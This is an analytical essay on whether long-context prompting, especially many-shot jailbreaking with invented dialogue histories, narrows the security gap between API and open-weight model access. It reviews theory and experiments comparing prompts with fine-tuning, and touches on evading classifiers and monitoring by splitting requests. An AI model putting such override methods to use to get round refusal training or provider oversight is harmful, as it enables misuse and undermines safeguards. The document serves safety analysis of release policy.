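# Does long-context learning erode the security gap between API access and weight access?

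## What API access and weight access each let a user do

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Companies that build these models let other people use them in two main ways. A company can keep the model on its own servers and offer it through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send text to the model and receive its output. Or the company can publish the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, for anyone to download and run. Someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it stops declining harmful requests. An ordinary API customer can neither access nor retrain the weights.

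Release policies rely on that difference. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document of the social enterprise Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, that proprietary models can tolerate higher risk thresholds than open ones because built-in safeguards and restricted access offset some of the risk. The security gap is how much harder it is to get harmful help from a model through an API than from its weights. But models now accept inputs as long as several books, and examples in the input change their behaviour. If a long enough input can do what retraining does, the gap is narrower than those policies assume.

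### Weights, prompts and safeguards

A language model is a neural network, made up of many layers of simple connected units, and each weight is the strength of one connection. Training sets the weights, beginning with pre-training, in which an algorithm runs the model through an enormous body of text and adjusts the weights whenever the model predicts badly. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

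Fine-tuning is further training. It changes the weights again, usually with a small dataset and at a small fraction of the original cost. Developers fine-tune a raw text predictor to make it follow instructions, and they fine-tune it to decline certain requests, such as a request for help in building a weapon. The latter is refusal training, and it commonly works by rewarding the answers that human raters prefer. A model that follows instructions but has no working refusal training is a helpful-only model. Refusal training sits in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, and it mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place. (Other methods, such as filtering dangerous material out of the training data, aim at the knowledge itself.)

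A second kind of protection, external safeguards, operates outside the model. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. The company that runs the system can screen inputs and outputs with classifiers, which are smaller programs that sort text into allowed and forbidden. It can also check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse and close accounts. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, argue that safety measures are better seen as part of the system than of the model, partly because a model lacks the context to judge who is asking and why. Downloaded weights come without the original company's servers, classifiers or account checks. A business building on open weights can add its own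 filters, but a person who wants harmful output has no reason to add them.

A model's context window is the text it can take into account at once, measured in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The window holds the operator's standing instructions, the conversation so far, any documents the user has supplied, and the latest request. *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus et al., 2024) reports that context windows grew over the course of 2023 from roughly 4,000 tokens, the length of a long essay, to 10 million.

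Long context windows matter because of in-context learning, in which material in the prompt changes a model's behaviour without changing its weights. If a prompt contains a few dozen customer complaints, each followed by the department that should handle it, the model will sort the next complaint the same way. Once the examples are removed, it behaves as before. Each example is called a shot, and a many-shot prompt contains hundreds or thousands of them. In-context learning can also be used for a jailbreak, an input that makes a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

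*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), an early survey of the field, placed in-context learning at one extreme of access and full fine-tuning at the other. It also described a middle position, in which the user can compute how small changes to the model's numerical inputs would alter its output, and can optimise those inputs directly. The result is a soft prompt, a sequence of vectors that need not correspond to any words, whereas a hard prompt is ordinary text. An API that accepts only text allows only hard prompts, so proofs and experiments about soft prompts do not automatically apply to its customers.

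### Four levels of access

Bengio and colleagues list seven degrees of openness, from models that nobody outside the company can use to models published with all their code and data. Four of these degrees matter for the security gap.

| Level | What the user can change | What the provider can see | What the provider can revoke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat product | The user's own messages and files | Messages, replies and account details | The account, the model, any feature |
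| API | Nearly the whole context, including the model's supposed earlier replies | Each request as it arrives; what it keeps depends on its data policy | The customer's access, the model version |
| Fine-tuning API | The context, and the weights of a copy on the provider's servers | The training data as well as the requests | The retrained copy, the training service |
| Weights | Everything | Nothing, once the user runs a private copy | Nothing that someone has already downloaded |

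In a chat product, the company writes the system prompt and keeps the record of the conversation, so the model's earlier replies in that record are ones it actually gave. Anil and colleagues note that ChatGPT and Claude.ai do not let users insert an invented dialogue history, and that the basic form of their attack therefore needs API access.

API access lets a customer write the conversation history that the model reads. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service by default keeps no history between requests, so the customer's software sends the full conversation each time. The earlier replies in it need not have come from Claude, the company's model. Customers can write these replies themselves to show the model the style of answer they want, but an attacker can also use them to present a long history of compliance that never took place. The provider sets limits on this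 control. Customers of Claude 4.5 and earlier models can write the opening words of the model's next reply, and the model continues from there. On every later model, the API rejects such a request with an error.

How much a provider sees of its customers' API use depends partly on its own policy. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company does not by default keep customers' prompts and Claude's outputs, except for its most capable models, called "Covered Models", which require 30 days of retention. Even for customers with a zero-retention agreement, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. Some Covered Models are open only to approved partners, and Anthropic applies its rules for these models on third-party cloud platforms too. Business customers objected to the 30-day rule, and Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention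 Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported in September that the company was backing away from it for enterprises in favour of a new arrangement. A provider that discards conversations can still block a request as it comes in, but it will find it harder to review a month of traffic and notice that one customer has been asking for a dangerous procedure in twenty harmless-looking pieces. Tse and colleagues write that API providers can monitor usage but have only a narrow view of what customers do with the output.

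A fine-tuning API lets a customer change a model's weights without holding them. The customer uploads a dataset, and the provider trains a copy of the model on it and keeps that copy on its own servers. According to *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (2023), OpenAI then charged $0.80 per 100,000 tokens of training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers needed to learn only a few basic commands. The provider can filter the data and inspect the result, and it offers less flexible methods than someone with the weights could use. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, argue that a provider can detect an attack through a fine-tuning API and revoke the resulting model, whereas nobody can do either with published weights. The provider may still fail to detect an attack.

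OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform. It notified developers of the changes in May 2026, and an update to *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024) confirms that the platform no longer accepts new users. According to the notice, as quoted in the developer-forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, existing active customers can start training jobs until 6 January 2027, and models they have already fine-tuned will run until OpenAI retires the base model. That leaves the context as most OpenAI customers' main way to adapt a model, so the power of long contexts matters more to the security gap than it did when anyone with an account could fine-tune a model.

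A user who has the weights has full control of their copy of the model. Toh and Jain list what a developer can do after release if it hosts the model itself: monitor use, limit its rate, detect anomalies, revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and withdraw the model. The developer can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and a fix reaches only users who choose to install it. Websites that host models can take files down, which Bengio and colleagues consider a significant barrier to casual misuse, but a motivated person can find a copy elsewhere. A developer would also lose these controls over a closed model's weights if someone stole them, so the protection an API gives depends on the company's own security. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft as of December 2025.

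### Five parts of the security gap

"The API protects" covers at least five claims, though writers on this subject often treat it as one. Long contexts do not affect all of them equally.

1. Override: whether a user can get the model to comply with requests that its refusal training taught it to decline.
2. Retained ability: whether the model, once it complies, still answers as well as a helpful-only version would. A model that agrees to everything and then gives vague or wrong instructions is of little use to an attacker.
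3. External safeguards: whether filters and account checks still stand between the user and the output.
4. Oversight: whether the provider can see the misuse and stop it, by closing an account or changing the model.
5. Cost: what each harmful answer takes in money, computing power, skill and time.

A long prompt acts on the model. It can affect override directly, and it may raise or lower retained ability, since good examples could improve the answers and crude ones could make them worse. It does not switch off a classifier that reads the output or hide the customer's account from the provider. An attacker can also word a prompt to get past a filter, and Bengio and colleagues report that filters are vulnerable to some attacks. But the attacker must then beat two defences with the same text, and the provider can change either of them quickly.

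A user with access to the weights pays only once to remove a model's refusals, because a retrained model stays retrained. Someone else may even have paid already, since Tse and colleagues point out that a single stripped copy can spread to a large number of users. An override through the context lasts only as long as the examples stay in the context, and the API customer pays for them again with each new request. The longest attack prompts that Anil and colleagues tried ran to nearly 70,000 tokens. At that length, asking a hundred separate questions would mean sending about seven million tokens, although reusing a stored prefix can lower the price. However, the API customer needs no hardware, while the largest open models take substantial computing power and expertise to run. Tse and colleagues conclude that the misuse risk from frontier open-weight models is concentrated among well-resourced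 actors. For someone with a laptop and a credit card, the API could therefore be the cheaper way to use a very capable model, provided that the override works and nobody intervenes.

### The erosion argument

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* raised an early concern, in its broader-impacts statement, that long contexts weaken the API's protection. Anil and colleagues had found that prompts with hundreds of invented exchanges could make several leading models, including closed ones, give answers they would normally refuse. They note that developers have commercial reasons to offer fine-tuning, which may override safety training, and write that their own results suggest that "even simpler and cheaper in-context learning is sufficient to override safety training". They ask developers to consider the safety problems of long context windows together with those of fine-tuning. They also describe the longer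 window as a seemingly innocuous product update that opened a previously unexamined line of attack.

That is a claim about override. They do not say that an API customer is as well placed as someone with the weights. The stronger conclusion takes an argument with several steps:

1. Fine-tuning removes a model's safeguards.
2. A long enough context approximates fine-tuning.
3. API users control the context.
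4. Therefore an API no longer protects against what people can do with the weights.

The evidence that fine-tuning removes safeguards comes from experiments in which researchers retrain a model on a small dataset and compare its refusals before and after. Toh and Jain cite one in which the computing cost was under $200 for a model with 70 billion weights. But these experiments concern only refusal training. Fine-tuning doesn't affect external safeguards such as filters, which people with the weights escape by running the model on their own machines. The word "safeguards" in the argument covers both kinds, and a context that imitated fine-tuning perfectly would get an API user past the refusal training but not the filters.

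The most contested step in the argument is whether a long context approximates fine-tuning. Mathematical results address what some prompt could achieve in principle, often under assumptions about the model or with soft prompts. Experiments on harmless tasks compare how much a model gains from examples in the prompt and from training on the same examples. Attack experiments measure how much long contexts weaken refusals. The most direct test is to compare how much harmful help prompting and fine-tuning each produce from the same model. The argument doesn't require full equivalence, because an attacker only has to reproduce the retraining that undoes refusals. This means eliciting an ability the model already has, which is probably easier than teaching it a new one. However, the prompt also has to be ordinary text, short enough for a real service to accept, and effective against a model whose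 developer has trained it to resist.

Anil and colleagues measured success with a classifier that detects refusals and by the probability that the model assigned to a harmful answer. These are reasonable measures of override, but they don't show whether the answers would have helped anyone carry out an attack. Retained ability therefore needs separate tests, with the helpful-only version of the same model as the natural baseline.

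API users broadly control the context, as the interface rules described above show, but the provider decides which parts they may write. Anthropic, for example, stopped accepting customer-written openings for the model's reply. The provider's software also reads the context, and a prompt with several hundred invented exchanges is conspicuous. Anil and colleagues acknowledge that a provider could watch for the repeated dialogue format, although changing the format did not stop their attack. A person who fine-tunes a private copy of the model exposes nothing comparable to the provider.

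The conclusion that an API no longer protects depends on all five parts of the gap, and laboratory work on bare models covers mostly the first two. For the other three, the relevant evidence comes from deployed services, including how well classifiers hold up against determined testers, what misuse companies have detected, and how quickly they acted on it. The security gap compares a model behind an API with the same model's weights, but the weights of the strongest closed models are not released. A real attacker therefore chooses between a closed model and whatever open model is available at the time. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that open models were less than a year behind closed ones.

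## Mathematical results on prompts as substitutes for weight changes

The erosion argument depends on the claim that a long enough context approximates fine-tuning. Some theorists have proved that a prompt has the same effect as changing the model's weights, or that it can bring back behaviour that training has suppressed. Others have found changes that retraining can make but a prompt cannot. How far each result applies to a deployed service depends mostly on what its proof assumes about the model.

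### A context as a weight update

Nearly all large language models are transformers, networks built from a stack of similar blocks. Each block represents every token as a vector (a list of numbers) and processes it in two stages. An attention layer first mixes in information from the other tokens in the context, and a small feed-forward network, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), then transforms the result. The context therefore reaches the MLP only through the attention layer's output vector.

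Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, used this structure to prove an exact equivalence. A block that reads a context computes the same output as a block without the context whose MLP weights have received a particular correction. Let $W$ be the weight matrix of the MLP's first layer. Let $a$ be the vector that attention produces for the current token without the context, and $a+d$ the vector it produces with the context. With the context, the first layer computes

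$$W(a+d) = Wa + Wd$$

A correction $\Delta W$ gives the same result without the context if $(W+\Delta W)a = Wa + Wd$, which simplifies to $\Delta W\,a = Wd$. Many matrices satisfy this equation. The smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries, is

$$\Delta W = \frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}$$

Multiplying this matrix by $a$ gives $Wd$, because $a^{\top}a = \lVert a\rVert^{2}$. Every later layer then receives the same numbers as before, so the output is the same. The correction has rank one, meaning it is the product of one column and one row. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, 2,000 numbers determine the change to all one million weights.

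For example, suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, the rows of $W$ are (1, 2) and (3, 1), and attention produces (1, 1) without the context and (3, 1) with it. Then $d$ is (2, 0), and the layer's output with the context is (5, 10). The formula gives a correction with rows (1, 1) and (3, 3), so the corrected weights have rows (2, 3) and (6, 4). They also produce (5, 10) when applied to (1, 1).

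The full theorem covers stacks of blocks with the shortcut connections that real transformers use, and it adds a correction to a vector as well as to the matrix. Dherin and colleagues checked it on a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression (fitting straight-line relationships to data). The two computations agreed to about one part in a million.

However, the correction depends on the token that the model is processing. Suppose that for another token, attention produces (1, 0) without the context and (1, 2) with it. The right output is now (5, 5), but the correction computed above gives (2, 6). A context is therefore equivalent to a separate weight update for each token, while fine-tuning makes one update for all tokens. Dherin and colleagues conclude that, in general, no single fixed update represents a context exactly, but they found an approximate one for a one-layer model by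 fitting a single correction to as many as 100 sample queries.

A bigger problem with using the theorem in the erosion argument is that it only converts contexts into weight updates. An attacker needs to do the reverse and find a context that produces a particular update, the one by which fine-tuning removes refusals. The theorem doesn't supply such a context or show that one exists. It holds for every prompt, including useless ones, and even for a network with random weights.

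The link to training is closer in simple settings. Dherin and colleagues show that, with a simplified form of attention and hand-chosen weights, reading a list of examples is exactly equivalent to one step of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, on those examples. They also trained an ordinary transformer on linear regression and compared placing examples in its context with fine-tuning its MLP weights on the same examples. Both methods reduced the error at a similar rate, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions. This is evidence that a context can work like training, but linear regression is very different from a chatbot's refusals.

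### Approximating fine-tuned behaviour with examples

Sharma (2025), in *Eliciting Fine-Tuned Transformer Capabilities via Inference-Time Techniques*, presents a theorem on whether prompting can reproduce the effects of fine-tuning, which matters to an attacker without weight access. The theorem states that for any permitted error $\varepsilon$, some prompting technique brings a base model's output probabilities within $\varepsilon$ of those of a fine-tuned version of it. The prompt in the proof is the fine-tuning data, written out as examples and followed by the question.

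The theorem assumes unlimited context and computing power, and a user who has the fine-tuning data. It also assumes that the base model is Turing-complete, meaning that with the right input it can carry out any computation a computer can. Sharma then relaxes the first of these assumptions. For answers of $l$ tokens from a vocabulary of $V$, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to

$$\frac{l\,\log V}{\varepsilon^{2}}\,\log\frac{1}{p}$$

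where $p$ is the permitted chance of failure. Take answers of 100 tokens, a vocabulary of 50,000, an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure. Leaving out the unknown constant, the formula gives about 324,000 examples, whose answers alone would fill more than 32 million tokens. That is over three times the longest context window that Anil and colleagues mention. Fewer examples may well be enough in practice, since the formula gives a sufficient number and not a minimum.

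The weak point is a second error term, $\eta$, for the mistakes the base model makes when it learns from examples in a prompt. Sharma assumes that $\eta$ is small, which is most of what the erosion argument needs to establish. The main theorem has a similar gap. Turing completeness implies that some input would make the base model compute the fine-tuned function. The proof then uses a different input, the list of training examples, and relies on earlier work for the claim that the model generalises from them as it would if trained on them. I therefore read the result as an estimate of how many examples are enough if in-context learning already works about as well as fine-tuning.

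### Reviving a behaviour that keeps some probability

An attacker doesn't need to reproduce fine-tuning in general. Refusal training usually makes compliance unlikely without making it impossible, and Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied this narrower case. They describe a model's probability distribution over text, $P$, as a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

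$$P = \alpha P_{-} + (1-\alpha) P_{+}$$

The weight $\alpha$ is the share of the badly behaved component before any prompt. The prompt changes the shares according to Bayes' rule. Suppose that $\alpha$ is one in a million and that each sentence of a prompt is ten times more likely under the bad component than under the good one. Each sentence then multiplies the odds of the bad component by ten, so the odds are about even after six sentences and about 100 to 1 in its favour after eight. If further training made $\alpha$ a thousand times smaller, the attacker would need only three more sentences to reach the same odds.

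The theorem states this in general form. A prompt that brings the model's behaviour within $\varepsilon$ of the bad component's exists, with a length in sentences of

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\log\frac{1}{\alpha} + \log\frac{1}{\varepsilon} + \log 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ measures how strongly an average sentence from the bad component distinguishes that component from the good one. For models in the Llama family, Wolf and colleagues estimated $\log(1/\alpha)$ at between 18 and 30 and $\beta$ at between 5 and 20. With an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, even the values least favourable to an attacker give a prompt of about seven sentences, although the bad component starts with a share of about one in ten trillion. Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B Chat with text expressing disagreeable attitudes. Their fitted values implied a prompt of about three sentences, close to the length at which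 the model's behaviour changed.

The theorem also extends to common defences. A protective system prompt increases the prompt length an attacker needs by an amount roughly proportional to its own length. Sampling $n$ replies and keeping the best-behaved one adds only a term in $\log n$ to the required length. In a conversation, the model's polite refusals count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more text to outweigh them. An API customer who can write the model's earlier replies would not need this extra text.

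Several of the proof's assumptions are hard to meet. The bad component must keep behaving badly after every possible prompt. If a developer trains a model to refuse even after a long series of invented examples of compliance, such a component may no longer exist, and the proof would not apply. The proof also builds its prompt by sampling from the bad component, which nobody can extract from a real model. Wolf and colleagues substituted a fine-tuned copy of the model, which an attacker with only API access to a closed model could not make without a fine-tuning service. Finally, the guarantee covers only the next sentence, whereas useful instructions for something dangerous could be pages long.

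The predicted prompt lengths of a handful of sentences also look too short, since Anil and colleagues used prompts with hundreds of invented exchanges. Either each of those exchanges carries far less evidence than a disagreeable sentence did in the Llama experiment, or the mixture picture is missing something about how models treat harmful requests.

### What a prompt can select: the coin example

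The same Bayesian reasoning also shows where prompting should fail. In *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) start from the standard result that a network trained to predict sequences from many sources becomes a Bayesian predictor if training goes perfectly. It starts with a prior probability for each source, based on how often that source appeared in training, and updates those probabilities as it reads. A prompt therefore serves as evidence about the source, and the right prompt can make the model behave as if the source were known.

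Their example uses coins. Imagine a model pretrained on sequences of tosses from coins of every bias, where the bias is the probability of heads and all biases are equally common. After $h$ heads in $n$ tosses, the ideal forecast for another head is

$$\frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

Suppose a user wants the model to predict flips of a coin that lands heads with probability 0.2. A prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails gives a forecast of 21/102, or about 0.206. A prompt of 200 heads and 800 tails gives about 0.201 and makes the forecast stable, so ten more heads in a row would raise it only to about 0.21. Prompting works here because the target is a single task that pretraining covered.

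Now suppose the user wants predictions for an even mixture, where someone picks either a 0.2 coin or a 0.8 coin at random and keeps tossing it. Before any toss, the right forecast for heads is 0.5. After one head, the 0.8 coin is four times as likely as the other, and the forecast rises to 0.68. After ten heads, it is almost certainly the 0.8 coin, so the forecast stays at 0.80 however many more heads follow.

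The unprompted model has no reason to stop at 0.80, because its training included coins that almost always land heads. After ten heads its forecast is 11/12, or about 0.92. Adding balanced tosses to the prompt lowers that number, but it also makes the model too slow to react:

| Prompt | Forecast after 1 head | After 10 heads | After 20 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer for the mixture | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
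| None | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 2 heads, 2 tails | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| 20 heads, 20 tails | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.66 |

The prompt with two heads and two tails comes close after ten heads, but only by coincidence, and it is wrong at the other two points. Matching the mixture requires a belief with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8. If a model starts with all biases equally likely, its belief has a single peak whatever tosses the prompt contains, and more tosses only make that peak narrower.

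Genewein and colleagues confirmed this with small neural networks. No prompt they tried, including optimised soft prompts, reached the best possible performance on the mixture. Retraining all the weights reached it, as did adding low-rank corrections to a transformer's attention weights, a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute.

The mixture limit has exceptions. A model pretrained only on coins with biases of one third and two thirds already has a two-peaked distribution over biases, and a prompt with equal numbers of heads and tails leaves it unchanged. An ideal predictor that covered every computable source could be prompted to imitate any of them, although the prompt might have to be extremely long. Genewein and colleagues consider their exceptions rather artificial. I am less sure that a language model's range of behaviours resembles a smooth continuum of coins more than a set of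 separate types, so the limit may constrain prompting less there.

The positive half of the coin example is probably more relevant to refusals, because complying with a particular kind of request looks like a single behaviour that pretraining covered. Typical prompts narrow what a model does, so the mixture limit would matter if an attacker wanted one prompt to reproduce the full range of a helpful-only model's behaviour, but an attacker can write a different prompt for each kind of request.

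Under the Bayesian account, prompting also cannot get a model to perform a substantially new task, meaning one that needs behaviour unlike anything in the pretraining mixture. A coin bias absent from training would not count as new, since the model can interpolate. Genewein and colleagues admit that novelty is hard to judge for the largest models. They cite earlier work by Petrov and colleagues, which found that prompts can elicit skills a model already has but may not teach tasks that need new attention patterns, meaning new ways of distributing attention among tokens. The reason for this limit is disputed. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that longer learned prefixes do shift a model's attention pattern, and argues that an inability to change the pattern is not why such prefixes perform badly.

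### Universal prompts and hard problems

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues (2023) proved in *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* that one specially built transformer with fixed weights can approximate any function in a broad class of smooth functions to any accuracy, given the right soft prompt. The weights contain an approximate version of every function in the class, and the prompt acts as an index that selects one.

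In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models*, Anwar, Saparov and colleagues (2024) point out that such a catalogue would make the model unrealistically large. Later work by Petrov and colleagues showed that a fairly small transformer can be universal in this sense without a catalogue. If ordinary training produced such models, developers could not make them safe against every prompt. But the proof uses hand-crafted weights and unrealistically long prompts, and Anwar and colleagues say it is unclear whether training on ordinary data ever produces such a model.

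Universality also fails for some simple transformers. Wang and colleagues constructed small datasets that a given one-layer transformer cannot reproduce with a soft prompt of any length. The same limit applies to hard prompts, because every hard prompt is also a soft prompt.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, also studied how well prompts can make a fixed transformer give desired answers to a set of questions. They proved that finding the best prompt is NP-hard when its length is at most polynomial in the length of the answers. No known algorithm solves every case of this problem efficiently, and most computer scientists expect that none exists. Deciding whether an adequate prompt exists is NP-complete even for a single question with a single desired answer.

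They also show that hard prompts are incomplete: for some sets of questions, no transformer can be steered to every possible set of answers by prompts of this kind. Length matters in both directions:

- When the answer is much longer than the prompt, the prompt's influence fades over the course of the answer. Simple counting leads to a similar limit. There are far fewer possible prompts of 10 tokens than possible answers of 100 tokens, so most long answers have no short prompt that reliably produces them.
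- When the prompt is very much longer than the question and answer, the question gets lost. The model tends towards the same answer for all questions that have the same length and end in the same token.
- When the prompt's length is proportional to the answer's, some transformers avoid both problems.

Because the question fades, a very long attack prompt might get the model to comply but also make it worse at answering what the attacker asked. The theorem doesn't establish the length at which this would happen in a commercial model, because its constants depend on the transformer.

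The hardness result offers providers limited protection because it concerns the worst case, and its proof builds a special transformer around a known hard logic puzzle. An attacker needs only a prompt that works, not the best one. In Wolf and colleagues' setting, with one further assumption, most long enough samples from the bad component work, so the attacker hardly has to search. The incompleteness result has a similar limitation. It shows that prompts can't produce every possible set of answers, but an attacker wants only the answers that a helpful-only version of the model would give. Yu and colleagues explain that their results don't contradict the universality theorems, because those theorems use soft prompts or transformers built for the purpose.

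### Why soft prompts are stronger, and who can use them

When a model receives text, it looks up a fixed vector for each token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each position in a hard prompt can hold one of 50,000 vectors. A soft prompt can hold any vector, including those between or far away from the vectors of real tokens. The attacker can also find a soft prompt by gradient descent, adjusting the numbers a little at a time to improve the result. A hard prompt can't be adjusted in such small steps, because there is no token halfway between two others.

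In the coin experiments, Genewein and colleagues tried every sequence of six tosses as a prompt for predicting the 0.2 coin, and none gave the best possible performance. A soft prompt of six vectors achieved it by pushing the network's internal state to a point that no six tosses could reach. Soft prompts even made a transformer with random, untrained weights predict the two-coin mixture fairly well, although its accuracy fell quickly beyond the sequence length used for tuning. The Bayesian account doesn't explain this result with the untrained transformer, which has no knowledge of coins for a prompt to select.

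*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) describes a still stronger method, which inserts optimised vectors at every layer of the network, not just at the input. In its experiments, optimising only the input vectors performed significantly worse. The paper ranks ordinary text as less expressive than either method.

An ordinary API customer can't use any of these methods directly. The API accepts text, which the provider's software converts into tokens and then into vectors, so the customer can't supply their own vectors. They also can't compute the gradients that the optimisation needs, because that requires the model's internal values. Anyone with the weights can do both, so soft prompts belong on the weight-access side of the security gap.

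### Restoring behaviour and adding ability

Together, these results predict that if refusal training suppresses a behaviour without deleting it, a suitable text prompt should be able to restore it. The same prompt should not give the model an ability it lacks. In Wolf and colleagues' formula, the required prompt length grows slowly as $\alpha$ shrinks but becomes infinite when $\alpha$ is zero.

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) found a way to test whether refusal training leaves the behaviour intact. *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* derives a formula for how a model's predictions improve as examples accumulate in the prompt, with separate terms for the prior probability of a task, how well the model knows the task, and how quickly it learns from each example. They fitted the formula before and after safety training to see which terms had changed.

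In the comparison of the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, training had lowered the prior probability of harmful behaviour but had not made that behaviour harder to learn from examples. This is the result expected under the erosion argument. Results from toy models were more mixed. Arora and colleagues trained small transformers on artificial text from five sources, then fine-tuned them on only one. A little fine-tuning mainly changed the priors. Enough fine-tuning also degraded the models' knowledge of the other four sources, so heavier training can do more than suppress behaviour, at least in small models. Larger models needed more fine-tuning before the examples stopped working.

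A good fit doesn't prove that the models are Bayesian. On the fine-tuned toy models, formulas with no Bayesian interpretation fitted the data about as well. But when Arora and colleagues fitted the first 5% of each curve from the models before fine-tuning and predicted the rest, the Bayesian formula did best.

Real models also depart from the theory in ways that can help either the defender or the attacker. Genewein and colleagues note that limited data, limited capacity and imperfect training keep a network from becoming an ideal Bayesian predictor, though they expect better models to come closer. A prompt also has less to restore if the developer has filtered the pretraining data. The attacker benefits, however, because a long prompt can carry new information, which makes the line between restoring an ability and adding one less sharp than the theory suggests. Anwar and colleagues describe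 how Gemini 1.5 learned to translate from English into Kalamang, a language new to it, from instructional material in its context. The model already knew how to translate and how to use a grammar book, and the prompt supplied the information about Kalamang.

An attacker could similarly use a long context to supply technical documents that a developer had filtered out of the training data. The attacker would have to find those documents first, which may be the hardest part, but the model could then help interpret them and work out why an attempt failed.

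## Experiments comparing the two kinds of learning on harmless tasks

The theory doesn't settle how closely prompting matches fine-tuning on real models with contexts of a practical length. Harmless tasks are convenient for measuring this because they have right answers. A researcher can put 1,000 labelled examples in a model's prompt, train another copy of the model on the same 1,000, and count how many new cases each gets right. Such experiments show which improvements a model can get from examples in its prompt and which need training, but they can't show whether a prompt overrides refusals.

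### Hundreds or thousands of examples in the prompt

*In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) was an early comparison of the two kinds of learning. Most of its tasks were classification, such as sorting bank customers' questions into 77 categories, and most of its models had seven billion weights. For a version of Llama 2 with an 80,000-token context, increasing the number of examples from 10 to 1,000 raised accuracy by an average of 36.8 percentage points across five datasets.

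They also fine-tuned Llama 2 in two ways. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, while LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources, freezes the original weights and trains small low-rank corrections to them. When examples were few, in-context learning usually beat LoRA, and on most datasets LoRA never matched it, even with more data. Full fine-tuning usually gave the best results, but only with far more examples than fit in the context. On the dataset with the most categories (151), neither kind of fine-tuning beat in-context learning when given the same number of examples.

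Bertsch and colleagues restricted the model's attention so that each example in a long prompt could draw only on its neighbours, while the final question could still draw on all of them. Accuracy hardly changed. This suggests that the model benefits from long prompts mostly by finding relevant examples and following their labels, and does little to combine the whole set into a general rule.

Zou, Khalifa and Wang (2024), in *On Many-Shot In-Context Learning for Long-Context Evaluation*, tested the same idea by deleting examples. They scored a model once without the 10% of examples least similar to the question and once without the 10% most similar, then divided the first score by the second. Scores of 80% and 64%, for example, would give a ratio of 1.25, meaning that the similar examples mattered more. Classification tasks had high ratios. Maths and summarisation had ratios close to 1, so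 the models weren't relying on a few close matches on those tasks.

Across 11 open models and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Zou and colleagues found that adding examples steadily improved classification and more slowly improved summarisation, but did little for translation or multiple-choice science questions. Maths improved only when the examples included worked solutions and the model was strong. Their benchmark, ManyICLBench, includes a group of tasks that a model can't do just by finding similar examples. On those tasks, every model's performance fell as the context grew from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens.

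Upasani, Wu and colleagues (2026) report similar limits for two Llama models in *Test-Time Adaptation via Many-Shot Prompting*. On the banking questions, Llama 3.1 8B stopped improving at about 50 to 70 examples per category, or roughly 3,900 to 5,400 in total. The larger Llama 3.3 70B learned faster but got worse at the longest prompt they tried. When the examples were worked solutions to hard science questions, it did best with four.

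Stronger models may also have less to learn from examples. Bertsch and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B up to 3,000 examples of the 151-category task, and accuracy levelled off early. At least part of the gain came from learning which category names were allowed. This mildly supports the erosion argument when it comes to overriding refusals, since "comply with requests like this" is simple to convey. It also suggests that adding more examples won't do much to improve a long, technical answer.

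### Facts in the context and facts in the weights

A prompt can supply information as well as examples, and models sometimes use information better when it is in the prompt than when they are trained on it. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Flash the same invented facts either in the prompt or through finetuning, then tested what it could infer from them (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*).

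One dataset described fictional celebrities. For those used in the test, the name always came before the description, and the model had to name each one from its description. With the whole dataset in its context, the model answered almost perfectly. After fine-tuning on the same sentences, its accuracy was near zero, because it chose other names it had learned to produce during training.

The advantage was smaller on a richer dataset, which described 110 categories of animals and objects in nonsense words. In-context learning still did better on reversed statements and simple chains of deduction, but it helped very little with categories that had only one fact in the training text. Long contexts were again a problem because the model confused facts, so for the largest datasets Lampinen and colleagues included only an eighth of the documents.

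Fine-tuning caught up with in-context learning, and in many cases overtook it, when the training data also included rephrasings, reversals and further inferences that a model had written after reading the documents in context. The weakness was therefore partly in the data, and someone with the weights could fix it by using more computing power before training.

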